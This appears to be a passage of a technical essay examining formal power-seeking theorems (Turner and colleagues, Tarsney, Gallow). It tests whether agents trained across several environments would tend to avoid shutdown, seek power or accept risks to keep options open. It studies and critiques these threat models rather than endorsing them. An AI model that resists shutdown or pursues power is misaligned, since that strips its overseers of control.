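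They then consider a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three further rooms and get a sword. They assume that all the weights are positive and different, and that the agent will leave for the sword whenever swords are worth more than keys. If it stays, keys must be worth more, so swapping the two weights makes it leave. A perfect maximiser would leave under either weighting, because it could finish with both items. The swap therefore changes the behaviour only of an imperfect learner that settles for the key.

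The restriction on the weights is also needed. If all four weights are zero, every permutation leaves them unchanged, so an agent that stays in the room when it has no reward will stay under every permutation.

Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm designed for hard exploration problems, had by then solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli expected it to be much more retargetable than DQN, and speculated that more impressive algorithms would generally be more retargetable. Both algorithms are now dated, but a training procedure can still be retargeted only towards outcomes it can find.

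### What the theorem still holds fixed

Theorem 3.6 does not mention states or transitions, but its conditions have to be checked again for each training environment. It compares one fixed pair of sets, A and B, under one group of permutations, and the environment is built into the function p, which changes when environment 1 is replaced with environment 2. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* counts the result among several power-seeking theorems that make substantial assumptions about the agent's decision situation. Thorstad expects many objections to the 2021 theorem to also apply to its extensions.

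The theorem can cover training on two environments without joining them. Let the parameter be a pair of reward functions, one for each environment, and let the permutations rearrange only the rewards for off-1, a and b. Let p give the probability of each outcome in environment 1, shutting down or continuing, for a network trained on both environments. If training meets the three conditions with n = 2, then for any fixed rewards in environment 2, at least twice as many rearrangements make continuing more likely than shutting down as make it less likely.

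But the first condition is now a claim about the network. Training in environment 2 might teach the network to shut down everywhere, so that exchanging rewards in environment 1 no longer changes what it does. Whether that happens is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle. The conclusion would also cover only behaviour in environment 1. A single goal that ranks outcomes in both environments requires a shared set of outcomes.

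Choosing Θ is also difficult. A developer who rewards a model when a repository's tests pass is unlikely to consider a permuted version that rewards some arbitrary state of the repository instead. If Θ contains only reward functions that developers might use, permuting one of them may produce a function outside Θ. Including every permutation satisfies the second condition automatically, but the majority may then consist mostly of goals that nobody would train a model to pursue.

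Turner and Tadepalli label their claims about advanced training as speculation. They suppose that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals represented inside the network, and that different reward functions would produce different internal goals. If so, they argue, reinforcement learning at scale would produce power-seeking agents under most settings of the reward function. The theorem does not establish which goals are consistent with training.

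They also expected, but did not prove, that a procedure that converges to a retargetable one would usually show the same tendency after a finite amount of training. Their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* covers a single game and is only partly formal, but its proofs still take several pages.

Theorem 3.6 does not require a finite environment, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does not identify a way to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent also sees only part of the state, so the analysis attaches rewards to what appears on the screen. This approach can't be used when the reward depends on something hidden from the agent, such as database entries it has never looked up.

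## Joining environments with separate states into one

Every majority result so far comes from reshuffling rewards over a single list of states, so the simplest way to apply such a result to two environments is to put all their states on one list. Turner and colleagues did not state a theorem for environments joined this way, but one follows from their definitions and proofs in a few steps.

### Building the joined environment

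Joining environments 1 and 2 gives eleven states, the five from environment 1 followed by the six from environment 2. Transitions within each part stay the same, and no action leads from one part to the other. A goal is now a list of eleven numbers.

The formal definition requires the same set of actions in every state, but the fork in environment 1 has two actions and the fork in environment 2 has three. We can fix this by giving the fork in environment 1 a third action that does the same thing as its second. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The menus in their theorems contain visit distributions rather than actions, so an equivalent action adds nothing to them.

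An agent in environment 1 never reaches environment 2, so each of its visit distributions is the old one with six zeros appended. At γ = 0.5, for example, shutting down gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) before the environments are joined and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) after. The rewards a goal assigns to environment 2 are multiplied by these zeros, so every plan keeps its value and the same plans are non-dominated.

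The swaps also carry over. Exchanging off-1 and a in environment 1 extends to a swap of the joined environment that leaves the other nine states fixed. It is still its own inverse, as the definition of a copy requires. If one menu contained a copy of another before joining, it still does, because the swap rearranges the first five entries in the same way and leaves the zeros unchanged. The theorems' other conditions concern which states the agent can reach, and joining adds no transitions. So the 2021 results hold in the joined environment wherever they held in the separate ones.

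Joining does not repair an environment that failed the conditions, though, so Proposition 6.9 still gives no guarantee in environment 1.

Joining the environments makes the orbits far larger. Eleven distinct numbers have 11! = 39,916,800 assignments, and nearly all of these move some rewards from one environment to the other. The argument doesn't depend on such moves, because its swaps stay within one environment. The majority therefore also holds among the 86,400 assignments that keep five given numbers in environment 1 and the other six in environment 2.

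Joining the environments therefore gives all goals reward vectors of the same length, but it doesn't link the rewards of corresponding states. Off-1 and off-2 have separate entries in the reward vector, and those entries can differ.

### Majorities in each environment and in both

With eleven distinct rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, continuing is optimal in environment 1 for 2/3 of the assignments and in environment 2 for 3/4, as before. When every assignment counts equally, the order of the rewards of off-1, a and b is independent of the order of the rewards of off-2, c, d and e. The shares therefore multiply:

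| | Continue in environment 2 | Shut down in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue in environment 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Shut down in environment 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Most goals favour continuing in environment 1 and most favour it in environment 2, but only half favour it in both. In other orbits, the share that favours it in both is even smaller. For example, suppose one of the eleven states has reward 1 and the rest have 0, which gives eleven possible goals. Continuing is strictly best for two of these goals in environment 1 and for three in environment 2, but it isn't strictly best in both environments for any of them.

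A weaker joint result does hold in every orbit. Swapping the rewards of off-1 and a, and at the same time those of off-2 and c, turns any goal that makes shutdown strictly best in both environments into one that makes continuing strictly best in both. Continuing in both therefore gets at least as many votes as shutting down in both, and in the table it wins by six to one. It doesn't necessarily get more votes than all the other combinations put together.

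The gap widens with the number of environments. For ten separate copies of environment 1, again with distinct rewards:

| Continuing is optimal in | Share of reward assignments |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.017 |
| More than half of them | 0.79 |
| At least one | 0.99998 |

A randomly chosen assignment favours continuing in two thirds of the environments on average, whether there are ten or ten thousand. But with ten thousand copies, roughly the scale of Meituan's training, the share of assignments that favour continuing in all of them would be about 10⁻¹⁷⁶¹.

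The joined environment supports the worry that a system will avoid shutdown in at least one of the places it operates, but it provides almost no support for the claim that most goals produce a general disposition to avoid shutdown everywhere. The multiplication assumes that each environment's final states have their own rewards. A single goal could instead rank outcomes that recur across environments, as a utility function over final outcomes like those in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* could. The choices would then be correlated, and the shares could no longer be multiplied.

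All these figures also describe an optimal agent rather than a single network trained on all the parts.

### Comparing POWER across environments

The two forks are now states of one environment, so the theorems can compare their POWER. If we swap the two forks, a with c, and b with d, the options at the fork in environment 1 become a subset of the options at the fork in environment 2. By Proposition 6.6, the fork in environment 2 therefore has at least as much POWER as the fork in environment 1 under most bounded reward distributions, at every discount rate. With independent uniform rewards, the values are still 3/4 for the fork in environment 2 and 2/3 for the fork in environment 1, but both now come from one distribution over the same states.

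Unlike the results about continuing, this result depends on moving rewards between environments. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 in environment 1 and between 0 and 0.5 in environment 2. The POWER of the first fork is still 2/3, but the second fork's drops to 3/8, and reshuffling rewards within each environment changes neither value. The majority appears only when the reshufflings also exchange the large rewards with the small ones.

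A common reward scale is therefore an assumption, and other work on several environments needs it too. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) look for one policy that does well under several models of the same problem, such as models from experts who disagree about how to preserve an endangered bird. They warn that if one expert uses larger rewards than the others, the policy may be biased towards that expert's model, and they suggest that the experts calibrate their rewards first. Developers who combine test results, pixel similarity and program crashes in one training run have the same problem, although they can at least normalise the scores.

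The comparison also doesn't predict behaviour, because no action leads from one environment to the other. If the agent could pick its environment in an extra state, it would pick environment 2 for 4/7 of the assignments, because four of the seven final states are there. In practice, the developers' sampling procedure determines the environment.

### When the agent cannot tell which environment it is in

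In the joined environment, the state the agent observes always identifies which part it is in, because the parts share no states. Real training doesn't guarantee this. For example, Xiaomi's coding environments looked the same with and without network access until the model tried a command that needed the network.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study hidden-label mixtures in which the environments have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. In their prior semantics, the environment is drawn once, with known probabilities, and the agent then observes the state at each step.

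Bovy and colleagues also allow the observations and rewards to differ, and they show how to rewrite the whole set as one joined environment. Each new state pairs an old state with the number of an environment. This number serves as the label; it never changes, and the agent doesn't observe it.

Both papers assume a shared list of states. Listing all eleven states satisfies this assumption for environments 1 and 2, but someone must then decide which of those states look alike to the agent.

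Suppose the two starts look alike, both environments are equally likely, and the same button shuts the agent down in both. Suppose the agent also learns which environment it is in as soon as it continues, so it can still pick the best final state. It then makes one decision about shutdown instead of a separate one in each environment. To decide, it compares the average reward of off-1 and off-2 with the average of two maxima, the higher reward of a and b and the highest reward of c, d and e.

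This changes the count considerably. With independent uniform rewards and equally likely environments, the share of goals for which the agent continues in every environment is:

| | Label visible | Label hidden until the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Environments 1 and 2 | 50% | 79% |
| Ten copies of environment 1 | 1.7% | 92% |

One environment with an attractive shutdown state is enough to break the pattern when the label is visible. When the label is hidden, that environment counts for only a tenth of the total, and continuing has the better average result in the other nine.

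Most goals in every orbit also favour continuing, whatever the agent believes about the odds. Exchanging off-1 with a and off-2 with c turns any goal that favours the shutdown button into one that favours continuing. Using b and d instead of a and c gives a second set of such goals that doesn't overlap with the first, so at least twice as many goals favour continuing as favour the shutdown button. This result uses the counting argument rather than the 2021 theorems themselves, which assume that the agent sees the full state.

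The result depends on how the actions in the two environments match up. If the action that shuts the agent down in environment 1 keeps it running in environment 2, and vice versa, an agent that can't tell the starting states apart will always shut down in exactly one environment. If the agent still doesn't know the label at the fork, it also matters whether the third action in environment 1 duplicates the one that leads to a or the one that leads to b. That choice didn't matter in the joined environment with visible labels.

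### How beliefs change which action keeps options open

Two other environments, X and Y, each have three final states. In X, going right leads to a choice between two of them, and going left leads to the third. In Y, the directions are reversed. The agent finds out which environment it is in only after it moves.

With independent uniform rewards, a choice between two final states is worth 2/3 on average and a single final state is worth 1/2. If the agent is 90% sure that it is in X, the average values are

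right: 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65

left: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.517.

If the agent thinks the two environments are equally likely, both directions are worth about 0.583. The share of goals that favour going right also falls to a half, from two thirds when the agent is certain it is in X. So which action seeks POWER depends on the agent's belief, which is not a property of either environment.

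The copy condition doesn't settle the matter at 90%, because no relabelling turns one menu into part of the other. Going right puts a weight of 0.9 on whichever of two final states the agent prefers and 0.1 on a fixed state, while going left puts 0.9 on a fixed state and 0.1 on whichever of two the agent prefers. At equal odds, each menu contains a copy of the other, so neither side can have a majority.

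Beliefs also change as the agent acts. In an example from Bordais and Raskin, a deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player has to guess which card is duplicated. A player who starts 75% sure that card 2 is the duplicate becomes about 86% sure after drawing card 2, but only 60% sure after drawing card 1. If drawing carries no penalty, the player can get arbitrarily close to certainty but never reach it.

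Information therefore also gives the agent options. An agent that knew the label before moving could pick the best of all three final states in X or in Y, for an average value of 3/4. If there is no penalty for looking, checking the label first is at least as good as moving without it under *every* reward function, not just most of them. The agent has no such incentive if it can already see the label.

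The universal semantics replaces probabilities over environments with an adversary that picks the worst environment for the agent's policy. Suppose a goal gives off-1 a reward of 1 and off-2 a reward of 0, while the best the agent can get by continuing is 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. Always shutting down and always continuing both have a worst case of 0, but deciding by a coin toss guarantees 1/2 on average. Bordais and Raskin prove, for a broad class of objectives that a run either meets or fails, that the best guaranteed value equals the lowest value over all possible beliefs about the environment. In this example, the lowest value is at equal odds.

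*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the number of steps is fixed, such an agent never needs to randomise among more than n deterministic policies for n environments. The coin toss uses two policies for two environments. Because the agent tosses a coin, the goal in the example doesn't clearly favour shutting down or continuing. The choice probabilities in the retargetability theorem can represent this, but a count of goals by their optimal action cannot.

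### The epistemic POMDP

Even a visible label does little to help an agent that hasn't learned to read it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice on a limited set of zoos, it learns to read all of their maps perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, and then looking through the windows would have been better. The robot is in effect uncertain where the otters are, even though the map shows their exact location.

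Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. They start with a prior distribution over environments and update it on the training data. The epistemic POMDP is then a hidden-label mixture in which each episode's environment is drawn from the updated distribution. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

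The best policy for such a mixture need not be optimal in any of its member environments. One construction has two equally likely environments and three actions: staying and two switches. Staying always earns 0. One switch earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the other earns the reverse. Each environment has a switch that is best there, but either switch earns −0.5 on average across the two. The best policy without memory is therefore to stay, which is suboptimal in both environments.

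If staying stands for shutdown, this goal favours continuing in each environment but shutdown in the mixture. A goal can therefore be in the majority in every environment but not in the mixture. A majority can still favour continuing in the mixture, however. Suppose that each of the three actions leads to its own final state in each environment, with independent uniform rewards. By symmetry, each action is best for a third of goals, both in the separate environments and in the mixture. Two thirds of goals therefore still favour one of the two ways of continuing in the mixture, though not the same two thirds as in the separate environments.

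Being optimal in nearly every member isn't enough either, because it doesn't account for how much is at stake in each. Suppose switching earns 1 in 99% of cases and −199 in the remaining 1%. Always switching is then optimal with probability 0.99, but it earns −1 per step on average, while choosing at random between switching and staying earns −0.5.

Ghosh and colleagues also found the effect in trained agents. In one test, an agent had to keep guessing the label of a clothing image until it guessed correctly, with a penalty for each wrong guess. DQN learned to give one fixed answer per image, so when its first guess on a new image was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. A method that tried the labels from most to least likely did better on new images, although both methods performed equally well on the training images.

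They then trained agents on 200 levels of each of four procedurally generated video games. A method based on the epistemic POMDP, which trains four linked policies on different samples of the levels, beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of the games. With only 50 training levels of one game, a maze, the standard algorithm ended up worse than a random policy on new levels. The networks were small and the games simple by current standards, and the experiments did not involve shutdown. But the results suggest that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can face the same problem as an agent with a hidden label, even when it can observe every state fully.

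### Assigning utility to histories

The hidden-label examples used states and final rewards, but the counting argument works without them. Turner and Tadepalli gave partial observability as one reason for seeking a more general theorem. A direct way to handle partial observability is to let a goal assign a utility to each *observation history*, the full sequence of what the agent sees over a fixed number of steps.

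Each plan determines the probability of every history. The plan's expected utility is the dot product of these probabilities and the histories' utilities, just as its value was the dot product of visits and rewards. The proofs compare sets of vectors by their best dot product with another vector, so they work whether the entries stand for states or histories. If one set of these probability vectors contains a copy of another set, and the swap leaves the competing options in place, the majority result follows as before, even if the agent can't see the full state.

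Majorities can become much larger in this setting. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves its screen blank for ten steps, or continue and choose one of two images at each step. Continuing makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories available, and shutting down makes only one. For at least 1,024 out of every 1,025 reorderings of the utilities, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. If the agent and environment stay the same but the goal depends only on the final screen, continuing can lead to two final screens and shutting down to one. With distinct rewards, continuing is then better for two thirds of the reorderings.

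The larger number has a drawback, because the goals are different. A goal now consists of 1,025 utilities, and most such goals rank the sequences of images in no recognisable order. If the histories also record which buttons the agent presses, the majority can disappear. A terminal state still formally has actions, so an agent that has shut down can press either of two buttons at each step to no effect. That gives 1,024 histories with shutdown and 1,024 without, and a swap pairs them one to one.

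Randomness is a limitation here too. In a deterministic environment, each plan leads to a single history, which makes copies easy to find. A hidden label adds randomness, because the same plan can lead to different histories depending on which label is drawn. When the shutdown button is the same in environments 1 and 2, the probabilities still match, and the majority result still holds at any odds. In X and Y at odds of 90 to 10, the probabilities don't match, and describing the outcomes as histories doesn't change that.

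Environments share a list of histories if their observations have a common format, such as text or images. If shutdown leaves the same blank screen in two environments and everything before it looked the same, the two shutdowns are a single history and must have the same utility. The agent's observations thus supply the correspondence that was missing between off-1 and off-2. But a goal defined over these histories, like the rewards attached to screens in *Montezuma's Revenge*, can't distinguish outcomes that look alike to the agent.

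## Environments that share a set of outcomes

A correspondence between environments can come from the agent's observations or from deciding directly which end states count as the same outcome. In the second case, a single utility function ranks the outcomes. It assigns one number to each outcome, so as a vector it has the same length in every environment, however many states each environment contains.

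### One list of outcomes for two environments

Environments 1 and 2 together have seven final states. If each is its own outcome, the counts are the same as in the joined environment. If off-1 and off-2 are both the outcome "off", the two shutdowns must have the same value under every goal. A modeller could also match a with c and b with d, or could match off-1 with c and off-2 with a if shutting down in one environment had the same result as continuing in the other.

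If every outcome has a different utility and every ranking counts once, these choices give:

| Final states that count as the same outcome | Number of outcomes | Goals that continue in both environments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 50% |
| off-1 and off-2 | 6 | 58% |
| off-1 and off-2, a and c, b and d | 4 | 67% |
| off-1 and c, off-2 and a, b and d | 4 | 42% |

In every row, 2/3 of goals continue in environment 1 and 3/4 continue in environment 2. Given those shares, between 5/12 and 2/3 of goals must continue in both, and the last two rows reach these limits. Changing the correspondence can therefore move the joint share across its whole range without changing either environment.

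### Decision trees that end in a fixed set of outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney proves theorems that apply to environments that share a fixed, finite set of at least three outcomes. Each environment is a decision tree, with nodes where the agent chooses, nodes where chance decides with known probabilities, and an outcome at the end of every branch. The theorems cover every finite tree whose outcomes all come from the set. One tree could describe a web shop and another a code repository, with different numbers of nodes and different actions.

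A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice node, and may include random choices. Together with the tree, it determines a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome. The lotteries of all possible strategies form the tree's menu. With three outcomes, a lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes, and a menu is a region of that triangle.

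The agent maximises expected utility, so lotteries replace the visit distributions used in the 2021 theorems. Utility depends only on the final outcome, with no intermediate rewards or discounting.

### Random goals

Tarsney wants to know what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goal. The agent's utilities, all between 0 and 1, come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. It is *symmetric*, which means that rearranging the same utilities among the outcomes is always equally likely. It is *regular*, which means that every set of utility functions with non-zero volume has a non-zero probability. And it is *almost surely non-uniform*, which means that there is zero probability that all outcomes have the same utility, since an agent with such utilities would in effect have no goal.

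Symmetry is the probabilistic version of counting every reordering once. The conditions don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. For example, a distribution may almost always give one outcome a utility near 1 and the rest utilities near 0, as long as each outcome is equally likely to get the high utility.

Suppose the agent chooses between two trees, one of which offers more power by some definition, and picks at random if it is indifferent. Power in that sense is *weakly* convergent if, for every distribution that meets the three conditions, the agent is at least as likely to choose the tree with more power as the other tree. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the tree with more power for every such distribution, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that tree with probability 1.

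### Four definitions of power

Tarsney defines four ways in which one tree can offer more power than another, and Propositions 1 to 4 give the strength of each:

| Definition | The tree with more power has a menu that contains | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The other menu, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other menu in its interior | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled version of the other menu, and more | Weak |
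| Permuted interiority | A relabelled version of the other menu in its interior | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose that stopping leaves a choice between outcomes x and y, while continuing leaves a choice among x, y and z. The agent never does worse by continuing, and it does better if its goal ranks z highest, as a third of goals do. Otherwise it is indifferent and continues with probability 1/2, so its overall probability of continuing is 2/3. In general, if the larger menu has a lottery that the smaller one lacks, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything on the smaller menu. Slightly different utility functions also rank it highest, and regularity gives these functions a positive probability.

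A lottery is in the interior of a menu if the agent could move a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery on the menu. Suppose stopping gives x, y and z a probability of 1/3 each, while continuing lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent with one favourite outcome or two equal favourites then continues. The proof of Proposition 2 similarly takes the best lottery on the smaller menu and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which is possible unless the agent values all outcomes equally.

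Permuted inclusion resembles the copy relation in the 2021 theorems. It guarantees only weak convergence, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the larger menu anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two other sets of probabilities for the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper menu into part of the lower one. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference, so each direction is equally likely.

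With permuted interiority, the larger menu leaves some room to move in every direction, which breaks the tie. Suppose stopping gives z with probability 80% and x and y with 10% each. Continuing starts from 80% for y and 10% each for x and z, and lets the agent move up to five percentage points from one outcome to another. An agent that values y and z equally continues for the extra control. So does one that slightly prefers z, if the difference is less than a fourteenth of the gap between its best and worst outcomes. With independent uniform utilities, about 52% of goals favour continuing. Agents do not all converge on continuing, since one that cares only about z stops.

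Propositions 3 and 4 need a correction. Their proofs assume that, for any relabelling, a random agent is as likely to prefer a menu to its relabelled version as the reverse. This is true when the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can fail when three outcomes are relabelled in a cycle. Suppose stopping gives x, y and z probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and continuing gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. Each lottery is a relabelling of the other, so Proposition 3 implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. But an agent that values only x stops, while one that values only y or only z continues. If nearly all the probability is on goals close to these three, the agent continues about two thirds of the time. Both propositions hold if relabellings may only swap outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues required in their definition of a copy.

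### One goal in many environments

Tarsney considers one choice at a time and does not discuss collections of environments, but applying the same utility function to each environment in turn has several consequences.

Suppose ten environments each give x for stopping and a choice of y or z for continuing. An agent that assigns different utilities to x, y and z stops if x is its favourite and continues otherwise. It continues in all ten environments for 2/3 of goals and in none of them for the other 1/3. With separate rewards, the share that continued in all ten was 1.7%. With shared outcomes, the share stays at 2/3 even for ten thousand environments. Anyone who saw such an agent stop in one environment could infer that it would stop in all of them.

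Shared outcomes can also force an agent to make opposite choices in two environments. Let x be a finished software repair and y an unfinished one. In the first environment, a human engineer finishes the repair if the agent stops, but can't get access while the agent is running, and the agent can't finish it alone. In the second, no engineer is available and the agent can finish the repair itself. Stopping gives x in the first environment and y in the second, and continuing does the reverse. An agent that prefers one outcome to the other therefore continues in exactly one of the two environments.

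The result is less extreme if continuing can also lead to a third outcome, z, in both environments. Continuing is then better for two thirds of goals in each environment, but it is better in both only for the third of goals that give z the highest utility. With three environments, stopping could give x in the first, y in the second and z in the third, while continuing gives a choice of the other two outcomes. Continuing is still better for two thirds of goals in each environment. But an agent that assigns a different utility to each outcome stops in exactly one environment, the one where stopping gives its favourite, so no such agent continues in all three.

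A result that holds for every goal avoids the problem of combining majorities. If the menu for continuing includes the menu for stopping in each environment, stopping is not strictly better than continuing under any goal in any of them. If the menu for stopping lies in the interior of the menu for continuing in each environment, every agent that isn't indifferent among all the outcomes continues in every environment. In this case, if agents continue with probability 1 in each environment, they also continue with probability 1 in all of them together.

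But interiority is hard to satisfy when environments share a list of outcomes. The agent must be able to move some probability to every outcome on the list, which is impossible in an environment where one of them can never occur. If the list includes a booked hotel, no menu in a coding environment without booking tools has an interior. Even Tarsney's example for the last part of Proposition 4 has this problem, because the menu that is supposed to be larger contains only two of the four outcomes.

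The loss can affect behaviour as well as the proof. For example, there might be ten environments in which stopping gives x, y and z equal chances and continuing lets the agent raise the chance of one of them to 1/2. Every agent with a preference among x, y and z continues in all ten. Adding an eleventh environment that can also produce w allows for agents that care only about w. These agents are indifferent in the first ten environments and may stop in any of them. Under some distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions, nearly a quarter of agents are like this. With a hundred pooled outcomes and an environment that can produce only ten, the share can be close to 90%.

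One could apply the definition of interiority only to the outcomes that each environment can produce. The conclusion then holds for any goal that distinguishes among those outcomes, which is again almost every goal if exact ties between utilities have probability zero. But ruling out ties is an extra assumption about goals, and it may be a poor one for an agent that cares about only a few of the things that can happen across thousands of environments.

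Inclusion is less fragile, because it can hold even when an outcome is unavailable both after stopping and after continuing. If continuing lets the agent bring about any outcome its environment can produce, including those that could follow from stopping, then no goal strictly favours stopping in that environment, whatever else is on the shared list.

### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

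All four definitions leave many pairs of trees unranked, and Proposition 5 shows that no relation that ranks every pair can be even weakly convergent.

The proof needs only one choice between two options. Suppose there are three outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2.

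Tarsney describes these agents as easy and hard to please. If nearly all random agents are easy to please, they will nearly always choose to rule out an outcome, and if nearly all are hard to please, they will nearly always choose the boost. Both kinds of distribution can be symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, so these conditions don't determine which choice is more common. Counting orbits doesn't determine it either, because every reordering of (1, 1, 0) favours ruling out and every reordering of (1, 0, 0) favours boosting.

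A numerical measure of power would rank ruling out an outcome against boosting one, but it would not predict which option agents choose. One measure Tarsney considers takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages these probabilities. Ruling out an outcome scores about 0.69 and boosting one scores 0.65, but hard-to-please agents prefer the boost.

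More information about goals can settle whether ruling out an outcome is better for most of them. If utilities are independent and uniform, it is better for two thirds of goals, those whose middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. A training score that rewards a single passing outcome and treats all failures alike corresponds to a hard-to-please goal. One that only penalises one kind of accident corresponds to an easy-to-please goal. If different environments use different kinds of score, it is unclear which kind of goal the trained agent will have.

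Another way to get stronger results is to assume more about the environment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the force of instrumental convergence as still under investigation, and suggest considering hostile conditions in which people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones. Self-preservation might then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. But each added assumption reduces the range of environments a theorem covers, and broad coverage is the main advantage of working with all finite trees.

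Tarsney finds the results most informative for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no situation is better than having absolute power, and having nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects the results to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

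### Whether the results are trivial

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make its value a tautology. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, it is useful by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody infers that superintelligent machines will collect them. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help with many goals, but most people reasonably don't spend their lives trying to become one.

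Tarsney quotes the objection and replies that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but not tautologies. Gallow's definition depends on the agent's own ends, whereas menus can be compared by inclusion and interiority without referring to any goal. The propositions also imply that agents may accept losses or risks to gain power. If one menu lies in the interior of another, every agent with a preference among the outcomes will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger menu.

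The earlier example of raising an outcome from 1/3 to 1/2 shows how large that risk can be. Suppose the agent can get the larger menu only by gambling, and gets its worst outcome if the gamble fails. An agent that values only one outcome will accept a risk of up to 1/3, and one that values two outcomes equally and dislikes the third will accept up to 1/9. The limit for any other agent with a preference is between these two, so every agent with a preference will accept a risk below 1/9.

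Tarsney also replies that the propositions support more specific claims about survival and information. If a surviving agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing as it would if destroyed, then survival leaves it with every option it would have if destroyed. Free information, such as a look at a hidden label, also never reduces the agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is more tentative about resources such as money and computing power, since the claim that they help with *any* goal involves considerable idealisation.

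The reply answers the charge of tautology, but inclusion and interiority are so demanding that, as Tarsney accepts, real choices will rarely if ever satisfy them. The argument about survival, for example, doesn't apply to environment 1, where an agent that continues can reach a or b but not off-1. A third of goals strictly favour shutdown there, whereas none would if the agent could still reach off-1 after continuing.

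In a related objection to the 2021 theorem, Thorstad argues that agents would unsurprisingly seek POWER, since it only measures how well placed they are to achieve their goals, and that the theorem is equally compatible with an agent that uses its position to benefit humanity or save the whales. Under Tarsney's definitions, too, one agent can gain power without another losing it. In one of Tarsney's examples, several friends order a pizza together, and each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza.

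### Outcomes that record how they came about

Gallow raises a more serious difficulty for shared outcomes. In what Gallow calls a "small world" decision, two available acts could lead to the same outcome. In a "grand world" decision, each outcome also records which act the agent chose, so no two acts can share an outcome. Gallow argues that real decisions are grand world decisions. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over the world, even if taking over would eventually yield more digits.

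In a grand world, the outcomes available after continuing can never include all the outcomes available after stopping, so every act is the uniquely best choice for some goals. There can still be a tendency to keep options open. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, waiting on the first day is best for four fifths of goals, because four of the five prizes come later.

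This tendency differs from a drive to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. A random agent is biased towards playing Russian roulette, because only that option can lead to further choices.

Recording the act in the outcome also changes which goals favour continuing across environments. Without this record, no agent with a preference between x and y could continue in both repair environments. If a repair after stopping and a repair after continuing count as different outcomes, there are four outcomes instead of two, and a quarter of goals favour continuing in both environments. The ten environments with the same outcomes are unaffected, because x always follows from stopping there, and y and z from continuing.

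If outcomes also record the environment, no two environments share an outcome, and the counts are again those of the joined environment. Using a shared outcome set therefore assumes something about what the agent cares about. The assumption fits an agent that wants repairs finished wherever it is working, but not one whose preferences are specific to each workplace. Only experiments can show which description fits a trained network better.

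## Counterexamples from how states are counted

The choice of which details an outcome includes also matters within a single environment. The theorems compare sets of states, and the modeler has to decide which situations count as separate states.

Suppose shutting down in environment 1 leads to one of several off states, and the agent maximises average reward. With independent uniform rewards, the share of goals that favour shutdown is:

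| Number of off states | Who picks among them | Goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 33% |
| 2 | The agent | 50% |
| 10 | The agent | 83% |
| 10 | Chance, at equal odds | 26% |

Adding off states raises the share of goals for which shutdown is optimal only if the agent can choose the off state with the highest reward. If one of ten off states is chosen at random, the agent can expect only the average of their rewards, which is rarely high.

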